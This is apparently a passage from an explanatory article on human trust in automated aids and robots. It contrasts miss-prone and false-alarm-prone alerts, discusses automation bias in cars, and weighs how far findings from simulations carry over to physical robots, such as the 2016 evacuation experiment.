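| Aid | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20 dangers, no false alarms | 30 of 30 (100%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Gives 20 false alarms, no misses | 50 of 70 (71%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

Both aids are right 80% of the time, so a single trust rating could be the same for both, even though people should respond to their alerts differently. The experiment doesn't show that one kind of error matters more in general, because that depends on the consequences of each error. Outside a simulation, a missed collision is usually much worse than an unnecessary turn.

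### Cars on the road

The evidence from real vehicles is more limited. In the self-parking car experiment that Stites and colleagues describe, drivers watched the system more when they trusted it less, which matches the tendency in simulated tasks. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Tesla as a case study of people relying too much on automation, and identifies as influences drivers' familiarity with the technology and their trust in themselves and in the system. Much the same factors predict use in the laboratory, but a case study can't show how strongly each one affects what drivers do.

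### Which findings have held up

The best-supported finding is that trust falls after a robot's mistake and can recover. *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026) tested this with a robot in the same room that guided people as they built structures from blocks. Trust fell after the robot gave wrong instructions, then returned to its starting level after the robot apologised, explained the error and promised to do better. Trust fell more sharply among participants whose human partner made the same mistake, which is one reason to doubt that people are always harsher on machines.

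Other findings have had very different amounts of testing outside a simulation:

| Finding | On a screen | With a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| People step in less if the robot starts with low-risk objects | Chen and colleagues, 201 people | Chen and colleagues, 20 people |
| An earlier failure makes people less likely to follow a guide robot | Yes, in both the mazes and the simulated office | Not in the 2016 evacuation, where all 13 still followed |
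| Misses and false alarms affect different behaviours | Yes, with simulated drones | Not tested in the drone experiments |
| A robot that learns people's priorities gains more trust | Yes, in the second Michigan experiment | Not tested in the Michigan experiments |
| Trust settles as the Beta model predicts | For most people in Guo and Yang's data | Not tested by Guo and Yang |

The direction of an effect seems more likely than its size to carry over from simulations to physical robots. A real robot that keeps failing will probably lose trust, but an average rating of 0.65 in a video game is weak evidence of how a firefighter would rate the same robot. Behaviour is even harder to predict, since the effect of a robot's earlier failure on whether people followed it differed between on-screen simulations and the 2016 experiment in a real building.

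Wagner proposes testing many conditions in simulation, then taking the most promising ones to a few realistic experiments. This would save money, but researchers could miss a danger that appears only in a real building. People in simulations tended to avoid robots that had failed, yet 13 people in a real building followed one through smoke. Researchers would have missed this if they had dropped failed robots from their plans because of the simulation results.
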